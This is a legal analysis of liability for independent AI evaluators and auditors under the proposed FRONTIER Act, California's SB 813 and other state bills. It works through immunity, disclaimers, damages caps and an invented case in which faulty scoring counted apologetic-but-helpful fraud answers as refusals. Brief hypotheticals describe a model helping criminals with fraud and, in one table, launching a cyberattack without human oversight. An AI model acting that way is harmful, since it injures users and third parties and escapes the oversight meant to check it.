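An IVO must report at least every six months. Under section 5(f), its lead partner, or an equivalent official, signs each report to certify that:

- the report is accurate and omits no material information;
- the IVO was qualified to do the work;
- the IVO has no conflicts of interest;
- the assessment complied with the regulations.

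The promise of accuracy has no qualification such as "to the best of my knowledge". A partner who certifies a report as accurate without reading the test logs could face a fraud claim like the one in *Ultramares*, even if the partner believed the report. The partner later also signs an opinion on whether the developer's response to the report is adequate. The bill describes this opinion as a "professional judgment", so it would be harder to prove false.

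Section 5(o) bars an IVO only from "knowingly" making a material misrepresentation or omission, which is much narrower than the promise in the certificate. If a tester mistakenly types 990 refusals when the logs show 890, and the partner signs without noticing, the certificate is false but the IVO has not broken the ban.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An integrator therefore does not see everything the partner certified, although the developer must describe and justify each redaction.

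An integrator could also unknowingly keep relying on a published summary after the IVO has decided that its favourable finding is no longer valid. The IVO must tell the government and the developer within seven days, but the bill does not require anyone to publish that warning, and it exempts IVO reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests.

### Immunity when a catastrophe happens

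Section 5(q) protects a licensed IVO from all federal and state claims for loss connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The injured person, or a representative, must then sue in federal court and prove the case by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, where claimants only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not.

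The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Recklessness is not enough. An IVO that complied with section 5 and all applicable regulations and guidelines cannot be guilty of willful misconduct.

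The June draft followed the 2005 law so closely that it still referred to a "covered countermeasure", that law's term for a protected medical product. But the 2005 law also set up a fund to compensate some of the people it prevents from suing, and neither version of the AI bill does that.

Injured people would also have trouble getting evidence. They could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to move to dismiss the case and the judge had ruled on any such motion. In *Abu Dhabi*, the investors' best evidence of fraud was the rating agencies' internal messages. A claimant against an IVO would have to convincingly allege willful misconduct before seeing similar messages.

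Because the exception covers only death and serious injury, an IVO that deliberately lied would still owe nothing for financial losses in a catastrophe. Ordinary law treats fraud much more severely. The table applies the bill to three hypothetical losses. In the second and third, the model acted without human oversight.

| Loss | If the IVO was careless | If the IVO lied |
|---|---|---|
| An integrator loses $5 million because the model gives its customers wrong answers | Ordinary state law applies | Ordinary state law applies |
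| An integrator loses $5 million when the model launches a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | Immune | Immune |
| A hospital patient dies because of the same attack | Immune | Liable only if the family proves willful misconduct |

The $1 billion threshold could lead the IVO's lawyers to argue that the attack was worse than the victims had alleged. If the attack destroyed $900 million of property and seriously hurt nobody, the IVO would probably have no immunity, but if it destroyed $1.1 billion, the IVO would be immune from every claim for the damage. The bill also leaves unclear whether a catastrophic risk has "materialised" if a model that could have killed thousands of people kills ten.

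The immunity may not protect everyone involved in the assessment. It covers "an IVO", which the bill defines as an organisation, and does not mention the partner who signs. Under American law, people are generally liable for their own torts even when working for a firm, so a victim might sue the partner personally. A judge might extend the immunity to the partner to stop claimants from getting around it this way. The drafters could have avoided the question by naming employees, as the 2005 law does, or by adopting the British rule that signing an audit report does not increase a partner's civil liability.

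The bill requires subcontractors to meet all the IVO's obligations for their part of the work. But the immunity depends on holding a licence, which a specialist testing firm might not have.

### An integrator's ordinary loss

Most of an integrator's likely losses are far from catastrophic, so the immunity would not affect claims for them. The bill would not create a claim either, so the integrator would still have to prove negligent misrepresentation under state law, and the IVO would argue that it wrote its report for the government and the developer.

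Under Section 552 of the Restatement, someone with a public duty to provide information can be liable to anyone the duty is meant to protect, in the kinds of transaction it is meant to cover. This rule might help the integrator because its limits on who may sue are looser than those for an ordinary audit. The integrator could argue that an IVO has a public duty because federal law requires its report and makes the developer publish a version of it.

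The IVO would have a good argument that its reports are meant to protect people who might suffer in a catastrophe, because the bill's purpose is to prevent mass deaths and enormous property damage. A firm that uses a report to choose a chatbot for its customers is using it for something else, as Caparo did with Fidelity's audit. If a court agreed, the duty would mainly protect people whose claims the immunity blocks.

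An integrator would do better to use the required report as background and ask for a separate result on the risks it cares about. If the IVO agreed to address that result to the integrator, the federal immunity would not apply to an ordinary loss and the purpose of the work would be clear. The IVO would first have to check that such work was compatible with its licence.

### Auditors who sign without immunity

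The section 4 auditor does not need a licence, but it must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. Its lead auditor signs the report to certify "the results of the audit". This is a narrower promise than the IVO partner's because it does not expressly state that nothing material is missing.

This auditor has no immunity, even after a catastrophe. Suppose it certifies that a developer followed its own rules for protecting a dangerous model, and criminals then steal the model and use it to kill 100 people. The victims' families could sue the auditor for ordinary negligence. The auditor could argue that it owed them no duty or that its mistake did not cause the deaths, but it would have to make those arguments in court.

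The outcome might differ if a licensed IVO did both jobs for the same developer. The immunity protects the IVO against claims connected with a catastrophe involving a model it has assessed, not only claims over one report, so the IVO could argue that it also covers claims over its section 4 audit.

The June draft did not have this problem, because it gave both jobs to a licensed IVO with immunity. The July bill separated the jobs and kept the immunity for only one, and the sponsors have not publicly explained why. Section 4 requires audits to begin a year after the bill becomes law, even if no one is willing to do them. If insurers exclude AI work and auditors refuse to sign without coverage, developers might be unable to comply, as issuers of asset-backed securities were in 2010 when rating agencies refused to be named. The section 5 duty, by contrast, begins only after the government has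 licensed an IVO with the capacity to take on work.

### Penalties for a bad assessment

The bill's fines apply to developers. A very large developer that refuses to hire an IVO or give it access can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Section 5 sets no fine for the IVO, even for a deliberate lie. However, a general federal law makes it a crime to knowingly mislead a government agency about something important, so an IVO that lied in its report could face prosecution.

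The bill's main sanction against an IVO is the loss of its licence. The Commerce Department official in charge must revoke the licence if the IVO loses its independence, departs seriously from its approved methods or fails to meet its obligations under section 5, among other grounds. The official must also revoke it if a model the IVO verified fails to achieve adequate protection against catastrophe. The July bill added a defence to this last ground, under which the IVO keeps its licence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution, and the failure happened because the developer did not carry out the recommendation.

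Losing a licence could put an IVO out of business, much as removal from browsers did to DigiNotar. A regulator can also act without waiting for a victim to prove reliance and loss. But revocation doesn't compensate victims, and the regulator may hesitate if only two or three IVOs can assess the largest developers. Section 4 auditors have no licence to lose, and the ban on knowing misrepresentation does not apply to them.

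### What happens to state law

Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws Section 9 targets. The summary explains the penalties for developers but does not mention the immunity for IVOs.

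An integrator's negligence claim against an evaluator should survive this clause, because the clause covers obligations on developers and the evaluator is not a developer. The clause also lets states keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, such as negligence law. In the CalPERS case, the rating agencies argued that a federal law with less explicit wording blocked ordinary negligence claims, and they lost at that stage.

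The June draft may have protected these claims more clearly. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, states that the draft would preserve common-law remedies (claims developed by judges), including those over defective products. Section 9 of the July bill does not mention the common law by name.

The June draft's restrictions on state law and the section containing the immunity would both have expired after three years. The July bill has no expiry date for either. Under the June draft, Congress would have had to reconsider the immunity once it had some experience of how IVOs behaved.

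### California's SB 813

SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text and several earlier versions. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If they do, they can pay it a reasonable market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The law does not require a signature.

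It also has no rule on an IVO's liability for its own careless work. An integrator in California would have to meet the limited-group test in *Bily*. Designation might still help the integrator show that its reliance was reasonable, since the state would have recognised the IVO's expertise. But the agency must make clear that it is not endorsing any AI system.

Late changes to the bill may help evaluators. An earlier version defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements, such as for safety and reliability. Under the final law, the auditor examines the internal controls and processes needed to comply with state law. If a product proves dangerous, the auditor can argue, as TÜV Rheinland did, that it approved the company's procedures and not the product.

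The biggest change concerned the developer's liability. Imagine that a certified chatbot gives dangerous advice and an injured user sues the developer. The bill's treatment of the certificate changed three times:

- At first, the certificate was an affirmative defence. The developer could defeat the claim by proving that the chatbot had been certified at the time of the injury.
- Lawmakers then replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the user could try to disprove.
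- They later removed the presumption and, in the final law, made an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can consider it along with the other evidence.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists the last rule among amendments the bill's author accepted in July in response to comments from interested groups.

Under the original version, a careless certificate could have barred any claim by the user against the developer and left the certifier as the only realistic defendant. Developers would also have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The final rule reduces both problems, but it makes certification less valuable to developers, so fewer may volunteer for it.

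The rule applies when someone sues over harm from developing, modifying or using an AI system. An integrator sued by its customer could therefore offer the audit as evidence that it was careful. The rule does not determine whether the integrator can recover its losses from the auditor.

### Illinois, Minnesota and Anthropic's framework

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. Governor Pritzker had not yet signed it at the start of July, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that he had indicated he would. The bill requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report must describe its methods, list the people who worked on it and carry "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit".

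Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act uses the same words as Illinois for the signature and almost the same list of contents. In a negligence case, it could matter that Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", while the federal bill refers to generally accepted "approaches", frameworks and methods. AI auditing has few settled standards, so a judge might have to decide what either phrase requires. The committee's summary of SB 315 mentions no immunity for the auditor.

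The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would let the state's commerce commissioner license IVOs to verify particular risks. Using an IVO would be voluntary. If a verified model injured someone or damaged property because of a risk the IVO had verified, the bill would create "a rebuttable presumption against liability". The presumption would not apply to an integrator's purely financial loss.

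The Minnesota bill does not specify whose liability the presumption covers. Developers and integrators would rely on it. An IVO accused of careless verification might also try to, which would let it use the disputed verification as evidence in its own favour. The bill is stricter about licences than the federal one: the commissioner must revoke an IVO's licence if a verified model causes material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, even if the IVO was careful, though the commissioner may first give it a chance to fix the problem.

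Other states have considered their own versions. TechNet, a technology trade association, told the California committee about an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that AI companies could face conflicting requirements.

Anthropic also proposed rules for evaluators in a framework it published in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the framework would require developers of advanced AI to use an independent evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish a review stating whether the evaluator disagreed with any of the report's key claims. Anthropic also suggested exploring a licensing system and pooled or government funding. The committee's account mentions no immunity for evaluators.

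### The case for immunity

Supporters of legal protection for evaluators worry that nobody will do the work without it. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors that act in good faith and follow best practices. In *Sundance*, the Second Circuit raised a similar concern about ship inspectors, doubting that they could survive claims so far beyond their fees. An IVO's fee would also be very small compared with its possible liability. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a fairly thorough audit costs $1 million or more. Under the FRONTIER Act, property damage must exceed $1 billion to count as a catastrophe. An insurer would have almost no past cases to help it price that risk.

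The bill's sponsors are clearly concerned about a shortage of IVOs. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what prevents new ones from entering the market. If fear of lawsuits kept out all but a few large firms, developers would have less choice and regulators would find it harder to revoke a licence.

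Immunity might also reduce catastrophe victims' compensation less than it first appears to, because they could still sue the developer, which usually has far more money. An IVO with $10 million of insurance could pay only 1% of a $1 billion loss.

### The case against it

Critics of this kind of protection worry about how evaluators behave when the people who depend on them cannot sue. Justice Kennard raised this concern about auditors in her *Bily* dissent, and Germany's highest civil court raised it about medical-device certifiers. The German court's reasoning applies closely to the FRONTIER Act. If an IVO wrongly reports that a model is too dangerous and the government suspends it, the developer may lose billions of dollars. That loss does not come from a catastrophe, so section 5(q) does not protect the IVO from the developer's lawsuit. If the IVO wrongly approves the model and a catastrophe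 follows, section 5(q) blocks almost every claim, so an IVO worried only about lawsuits would be safer approving the model.

Other rules reduce this danger. An IVO that is too lenient can lose its licence, and existing law often protects people who report concerns to the government in good faith. But the drafters could have dealt with the imbalance directly by also protecting IVOs from lawsuits over honest warnings.

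Four trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, have also argued that AI auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence, and that companies and courts should be able to rely on their reports. They were opposing AB 1405, a California bill on AI auditing, so the argument may have been partly a way to delay regulation. Still, an integrator deciding whether to trust a signed result would want the same accountability and the same ability to rely on the report.

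A cap on damages would address much of the concern about insurance while keeping IVOs partly liable. Congress could make IVOs liable for careless work up to, say, $50 million per catastrophe and require them to insure for that amount. Insurers would know the most they could lose and would have a reason to check an IVO's methods before selling it a policy. Kennard suggested a cap for auditors, and Utah once let certificate authorities state one in each certificate. The FRONTIER Act has no cap and does not itself require IVOs to carry insurance.

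## An integrator's claim, worked through

The following case is invented. A developer pays an evaluator $150,000 to test version 4.1 of its model. Their contract states that the developer will show the result to 12 business customers who are deciding whether to build on the model, without naming them. The evaluator gives the model 1,000 dangerous prompts, such as requests for help with fraud, and signs a report stating that the model refused 990. It had actually refused 890. The evaluator's scoring software had counted every answer that began with an apology as a refusal, including 100 in which the model apologised and then helped.

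An integrator, one of the 12 customers, reads the report, which contains no disclaimer, and builds a customer-service assistant on the model. It also tries 20 dangerous prompts, and the model refuses them all. With a true failure rate of 11%, the model would refuse all 20 about one time in ten. After the launch, criminals use the assistant to defraud the integrator's customers. The integrator spends $20 million compensating the customers and withdrawing the product. Its contract with the developer excludes liability for such losses, so it sues the evaluator for negligent misrepresentation.

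The integrator can easily prove from the logs that the score was false. It should also be able to prove carelessness, because about one in ten of the answers marked as refusals was mismarked. A tester who read 50 of them at random would have had a better than 99% chance of finding a mistake.

The amount is more open to argument. The evaluator could say that the integrator had accepted a failure rate of 1%, and that 10 of every 110 failures would have happened at that rate anyway. If every failure cost the same, this would reduce the claim by about $1.8 million. The integrator would answer that it would not have launched if it had known the true score.

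### Whether the evaluator owed a duty

The integrator loses under New York's test because the evaluator did not know of this particular customer and never dealt with it. If the report had also falsely stated that a second tester checked the scoring, the integrator could have a fraud claim, as in *Ultramares*, which would not require proving a duty of care.

Section 552 favours the integrator. The evaluator knew that the developer wanted to guide 12 customers and what those customers were deciding. Section 552 does not require it to have known their names. The evaluator's best argument would be about the kind of transaction. If the developer had told it that the customers were planning small trials, a nationwide launch might count as a different and much larger risk.

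The integrator would probably win under *Caparo* too, because the evaluator had agreed to a purpose that included customers' buying decisions. The evaluator would argue that it expected customers to run their own safety tests, and would point to the 20 prompts the integrator ran. But 20 prompts can't replace 1,000, and the evaluator would need evidence that customers usually test more than the integrator did.

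The reasoning in *Bathurst* only partly supports the integrator's claim. Like S&P, the evaluator knew the purpose of its work and the maximum number of claimants. But S&P also knew how much they could lose, because an investor's loss was limited to the price of the notes. An integrator can lose many times what it pays for a model. It can also test the model through the developer's interface, whereas the councils had no practical way to check the rating. An Australian judge might still find a duty of care, but the integrator would have an easier claim for misleading conduct, which does not require such a duty. By signing the score, the evaluator implied that it had taken reasonable care over it.

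The table shows how the answer on duty changes with what the evaluator knew.

| What the evaluator knew or did | New York | Section 552 | *Caparo* | *Bathurst* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted the report online, with no particular customers in mind | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Wrote it for 12 unnamed customers | No | Yes | Probably | Possibly |
| Knew in advance that the integrator was one of them | Probably not | Yes | Probably | Probably |
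| Also discussed the launch with the integrator and assured it that the score was sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Naming the integrator in advance therefore helps it less in New York than it might expect. The integrator needs evidence of direct dealings, such as an email from the evaluator confirming that it understands what the integrator will do with the score. If the evaluator were a licensed IVO, the FRONTIER Act's immunity would not change any of these answers, because a $20 million fraud is not a catastrophe under the bill.

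### If the integrator fine-tuned the model

Fine-tuning means training a model further on new data, such as the integrator's customer-service records. It can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. The evaluator tested the model as the developer supplied it, so its report does not describe the fine-tuned version.

The integrator could reasonably use the report to choose version 4.1 as its starting point, but not to decide that the fine-tuned model was ready to launch, because nobody had measured how often that model refused dangerous prompts. If the integrator spent $2 million of the $20 million on fine-tuning and lost the rest after the launch, a court might award only the $2 million.

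To recover more, the integrator could try to show that fine-tuning made little difference. Experts could run the criminals' prompts on both models. If the original version 4.1 also helped with 90% of them, the fault that the evaluator missed probably caused most of the loss. This would be good evidence of causation, but it would not explain why the integrator launched without a new test. The comparison also requires access to the original model, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time of the lawsuit.

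Smaller changes weaken the claim less. An evaluator must expect customers to give the model instructions about their products, so adding a short set of them should not make reliance on the result unreasonable. Switching off the safety filter probably would. If the developer replaces version 4.1 with version 4.2 without telling the integrator, the integrator has done nothing wrong, but it has a stronger claim against the developer than against the evaluator.

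### If the integrator ran no tests

Now suppose the integrator launched the original model without testing it on any dangerous prompts. Testing 100 would probably have alerted the integrator to the problem, because the model would have failed on about 11 at the true rate, compared with about one at the reported rate. The integrator would answer that customers ask for a signed result so they don't have to repeat the test.

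That answer is reasonable for a 1,000-prompt test that needs expert scoring, but weaker for a check that two employees could finish in a day. The evaluator could argue that the integrator could have protected itself by running that check, which would matter most in England and Australia. In California, the evaluator would have to overcome the standard from the CalPERS case, under which reliance is unjustified only if it was irrational.

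Some courts might instead reduce the award. If a judge held the integrator 25% responsible for its own loss, it would recover $15 million. American states differ on whether to reduce awards this way in negligent misrepresentation cases, and Jagot did not reduce the Australian councils' awards.

### If a user was hurt

Suppose the model tells a user to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure the user's lungs. The user could sue the evaluator for ordinary negligence without having seen the report. Under section 324A, the claim would be strongest if the developer had relied on the evaluator's tests instead of running its own. The evaluator would have a better defence if the prompts it tested had nothing to do with chemicals.

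The user would probably sue the integrator as well. If the integrator paid $1 million, it could often ask a court to make the evaluator contribute, provided the evaluator was also legally responsible for the injury. If the evaluator were 30% at fault, it would owe the integrator $300,000. The integrator could seek this contribution even if New York's test barred its own claim for financial loss, but it would recover nothing for lost sales.

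### Three ways to word the report

The original report had no disclaimer. Suppose that the evaluator had instead written "no one may rely on this", or had used this more precise wording:

> This result covers version 4.1, with its standard filter on, and the 1,000 English prompts in the annex. It does not cover modified versions. We accept responsibility to the 12 listed customers for taking reasonable care in running and scoring the test, up to $2 million per customer.

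| Wording | What a reader is entitled to believe | Effect on the $20 million claim |
|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | The evaluator took reasonable care in running and scoring the test | The integrator can claim the full loss if it proves a duty |
| "No one may rely on this" | The evaluator honestly believes the score | The claim may fail altogether |
| Precise scope and a cap | The evaluator took reasonable care over this test of this version, and will pay up to $2 million if it did not | The integrator can probably recover $2 million |

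Even without a disclaimer, the reader is not entitled to believe that the model is safe for every use, because the score covers only 1,000 prompts and a careful evaluator can still miss things.

If a court enforces "No one may rely on this", the reader is left with little more than a fraud claim. The sentence also contradicts the term in the evaluator's own contract that customers will use the report to make a decision. Jagot found a similar contradiction in S&P's disclaimers, and the California court let CalPERS sue despite a warning against reliance. An English judge might enforce the sentence against a large integrator, as in *Barclays*, although Grant Thornton's clause disclaimed responsibility more clearly. The integrator therefore can't tell in advance whether its claim is worth $20 million or nothing.

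The precise wording gives the integrator a smaller but much more certain claim. By listing the customers, the evaluator gives up most of its arguments about duty. The words "for each customer" matter because if the $2 million were a total and all 12 customers lost money, they would receive less than $170,000 each.

A liability cap can greatly reduce how much a customer recovers. After a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in July 2024, Delta Air Lines said it had lost more than $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract capped its liability to Delta in the single-digit millions.

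But courts do not enforce every cap. JD Supra's *California Supreme Court Bars Damages Limitations for Willful Injury* describes a contract that limited each company's liability to its revenue from certain products over the previous 24 months. The court held that such limits cannot cover deliberate harm. Contracts can also make exceptions to their caps. Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* reports that the bleach maker Clorox was able to continue with a claim for about $380 million against Cognizant, its technology contractor, because their cap did not apply to gross negligence. Clorox alleged that Cognizant's help desk had improperly reset login credentials and ignored warning signs. If the evaluator's cap had the same exception, the integrator would argue that failing to read even 50 answers was gross negligence.

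The integrator should also ask for the precise wording in a reliance letter that both sides sign. If a cap appears only in the report, the parties could dispute whether the integrator agreed to it.

### What extra care is worth to the evaluator

The wording also affects how carefully the evaluator works. Suppose that before signing, it could pay a second team $50,000 to rescore the answers and check the software, which would cut the chance of a costly error from 3% to 1%. Such an error would cost the integrator $20 million and the evaluator $1 million in lost business, apart from any damages.

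The extra care is worth 2% of everything the evaluator would lose from an error:

**Value of care = 0.02 × (damages + $1 million)**

| Rule | Damages after an error | Value of care to the evaluator | Worth spending $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $20 million | $420,000 | Yes |
| $2 million cap | $2 million | $60,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| $1.5 million cap | $1.5 million | $50,000 | Break-even |
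| Total disclaimer | Nothing | $20,000 | No |

The second team saves the integrator $400,000 on average, eight times what it costs. An evaluator with a $2 million cap would hire the team, but one with a total disclaimer would not. A cap well below the likely loss encourages only cheap precautions, however. The capped evaluator would not pay for a further $100,000 check that removed the remaining 1% risk, because the check would be worth only $30,000 to the evaluator, although it would save the integrator $200,000 on average.

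### Where the calculation fails

The figures assume that someone discovers every costly error and traces it to the evaluator. Many errors would never be traced, because a company that suffers a fraud may not know the model contributed, or may blame its own staff. If only a quarter of errors led to damages and lost business, full liability would make care worth $105,000 and the $2 million cap would make it worth $15,000. The break-even cap would rise from $1.5 million to $9 million. If fewer than about 12% of errors were traced, even full liability would not justify spending the $50,000.

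The $1 million reputational loss is also a guess. If it were $2.5 million, the evaluator would hire the second team even with a total disclaimer. But a loss that large is nearly 17 times its fee for this test, so it would have to expect to lose many clients. Barnett argues in *Intermediaries Revisited* that established certification markets settle on a few firms, partly because customers find it costly to switch and hard to judge the quality of the work. Those firms have valuable reputations to protect, but they can also save money by periodically spending less on accuracy.

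A reputation for strictness may not even attract business. Coffee (2019), in *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, suggests that many companies want an undemanding audit, and that investors cannot tell a good audit from a mediocre one. Audit firms then compete on price and on how easy they are to work with. Coffee cites an international group of audit regulators whose members found deficiencies in 40% of the audits they inspected in 2017. Regulators may have picked riskier audits to inspect, so the rate across all audits may have been lower.

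Full liability also depends on the evaluator being able to pay. If it has only $3 million in assets and insurance, a $20 million judgment costs it $3 million, and care is worth $80,000 to it instead of $420,000. Insurance could raise the amount available to the integrator, but it would weaken the evaluator's incentive to be careful unless the insurer charged careless evaluators more.

The table treats the evaluator as liable for every costly error, including those that remain after it takes care. Under a negligence rule that courts applied perfectly, an evaluator that hired the second team would owe no damages for the remaining errors either. It would avoid a 3% chance of paying $20 million, an expected cost of $600,000, as well as the $20,000 in expected reputational loss. But courts make mistakes, and AI evaluators have few settled standards to follow, so the evaluator could not count on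 that protection.

Finally, the evaluator may find it cheaper to disclaim liability than to reduce it through more careful work. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, notes that gatekeepers (auditors and other outsiders who vouch for companies) may try harder to escape liability than to prevent their clients' wrongdoing. If a lawyer can draft an enforceable disclaimer for $5,000, the evaluator has little reason to spend $50,000 on rescoring. Liability encourages care only if the law or the evaluator's customers stop the evaluator from disclaiming everything.

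### Partnoy's proposal: a fixed share of the damages

*Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, a 2001 paper by the American law professor Frank Partnoy, proposed strict liability for gatekeepers in securities markets, meaning the accountants, banks and lawyers who vouch for a company's statements. If the company paid damages for misleading investors, the gatekeepers who had vouched for the misleading statements would automatically have to pay too, however careful they had been. Each could limit its payment by announcing in advance what percentage of the company's damages it would cover. The law would set a minimum, perhaps the gatekeeper's fee or between 1% and 5%.

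If the developer in the invented case had to pay $20 million, an evaluator that had accepted a 10% share would pay $2 million, the same as under the cap. Hiring the second team breaks even at a share of 7.5%. At 5%, the top of Partnoy's suggested range for the minimum, the second team would be worth only $40,000 to the evaluator, so the evaluator would not hire it.

The percentage would also keep the price of an evaluation manageable. With the remaining 1% chance of error, an evaluator strictly liable for the full $20 million would face expected damages of $200,000, more than its fee. If it were liable for only 10%, it would need to charge about $20,000 more.

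But the developer in the invented case had excluded its own liability by contract, so an evaluator responsible for 10% of that liability would owe nothing. Partnoy designed the plan for securities, where American law does not let companies make investors waive such claims. A legislature adapting the plan for AI would have to calculate the evaluator's share from the integrator's proven loss.

Automatic compensation could also make integrators careless. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* says that even small mistakes in applying a negligence standard distort how much care people take, which favours strict liability. But it adds that this conclusion ignores what victims could have done to protect themselves. Partnoy's percentage limit partly addresses that concern, because an integrator that would still bear 90% of the loss has a strong reason to try 100 prompts.

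Partnoy acknowledges that courts would still have to decide which false statements each gatekeeper had covered. The evaluator might argue that the criminals had used a type of fraud missing from its prompts. He also accepts that liability would deter nobody if gatekeepers could insure against all of it.

### Coffee's alternative: a multiple of the fee

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, also proposed strict liability for gatekeepers other than lawyers, but they would insure investors only up to a multiple, such as ten, of the highest annual revenue they had recently received from the client. If the evaluator had earned only $150,000 from the developer that year, its limit with a multiple of ten would be $1.5 million, equal to the break-even cap.

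Coffee doubted that gatekeepers would choose high enough percentages. A handful of large firms might all settle on low ones, investors might ignore the figure during a boom, and company managers might prefer a gatekeeper with little to lose. A limit set as a multiple of the gatekeeper's revenue from the client would leave less to bargaining and be less likely to bankrupt the gatekeeper. It would also rise with the gatekeeper's dependence on the client, so the gatekeeper would have more to lose from an error when it had more reason to please the client. If the developer bought four evaluations a year for $600,000, the evaluator's limit would be $6 million and care would be worth $140,000.

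Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, objected that a client's fees do not measure the harm an error could cause. He added that a gatekeeper could not charge a risky client more without raising its own liability, and that the two sides would argue over what counted as revenue. In his view, investors could more easily compare published percentages, and smaller firms could compete with the largest by accepting a higher percentage. A new AI evaluator with no reputation could compete in the same way.

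Partnoy's figures also show why the multiple might suit auditors better than AI evaluators. The average American audit fee in one study was $1.3 million, so a limit of ten times the fee would have been $13 million, not far below average securities class-action settlements of about $15 million to $25 million. In the invented case, the same multiple covers only 7.5% of the loss. An evaluator that works for free, as METR did at Anthropic, would have a limit of zero. Regulators could add a fixed minimum, but to set it they would have to estimate the harm after all.

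By 2019 Coffee was looking for remedies that did not depend on lawsuits, because British and European rules discourage investors from suing together. He proposed that regulators publicly grade auditors on a curve, and that shareholders with perhaps 10% of a company be able to put a replacement auditor to a vote. Integrators have no vote at a developer, but large ones could refuse to buy from it unless it used an evaluator with a good grade.

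### Langenbucher's case for accreditation and disclosure

Langenbucher thinks even limited strict liability is a poor fit for AI evaluators. Experts still disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" means, so an evaluator can't predict what a court will count as an error, and insurers will find the risk hard to price. Readers may treat a narrow test as approval of the whole product. And an evaluator with limited access to the model and its data is often not the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

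She would instead require accreditation and independence, and split disclosure into two layers. Evaluators would publish their general methods and standards, but report each company's result as a short certificate or score to protect its trade secrets. Developers would also need people, perhaps on a board committee, who could understand the evaluator's findings and receive them without interference from management. Farley and Lansang similarly favour compulsory audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government supervision.

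Her objections are strongest when a developer hides evidence or when the evaluator has to judge something like fairness. They are weaker in the invented case, because nobody disputes that helping with fraud is not a refusal, and the evaluator had all the model's answers and could have checked them more easily than anyone else. A legislature could make evaluators liable for measurements of this kind without making them guarantee every judgement.

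If the published method had included the rule about apologies, a rival evaluator might have noticed the flaw. Disclosure would not have helped if the method was sound and the software had a bug, since outsiders would see only the score. Langenbucher accepts that publishing methods could also deprive evaluators of a competitive advantage and lock in standards too early.

One clear advantage of accreditation over lawsuits is that a supervisor can look for errors before anyone loses money. If the supervisor rescored one evaluation in five, found every costly error in those it checked, and withdrew a licence worth $10 million whenever it found one, the threat would make care worth $40,000 to the evaluator. Added to the $20,000 from reputation, this would equal the incentive from a $2 million cap, even if every report carried a total disclaimer. But the integrator would still bear its $20 million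 loss.
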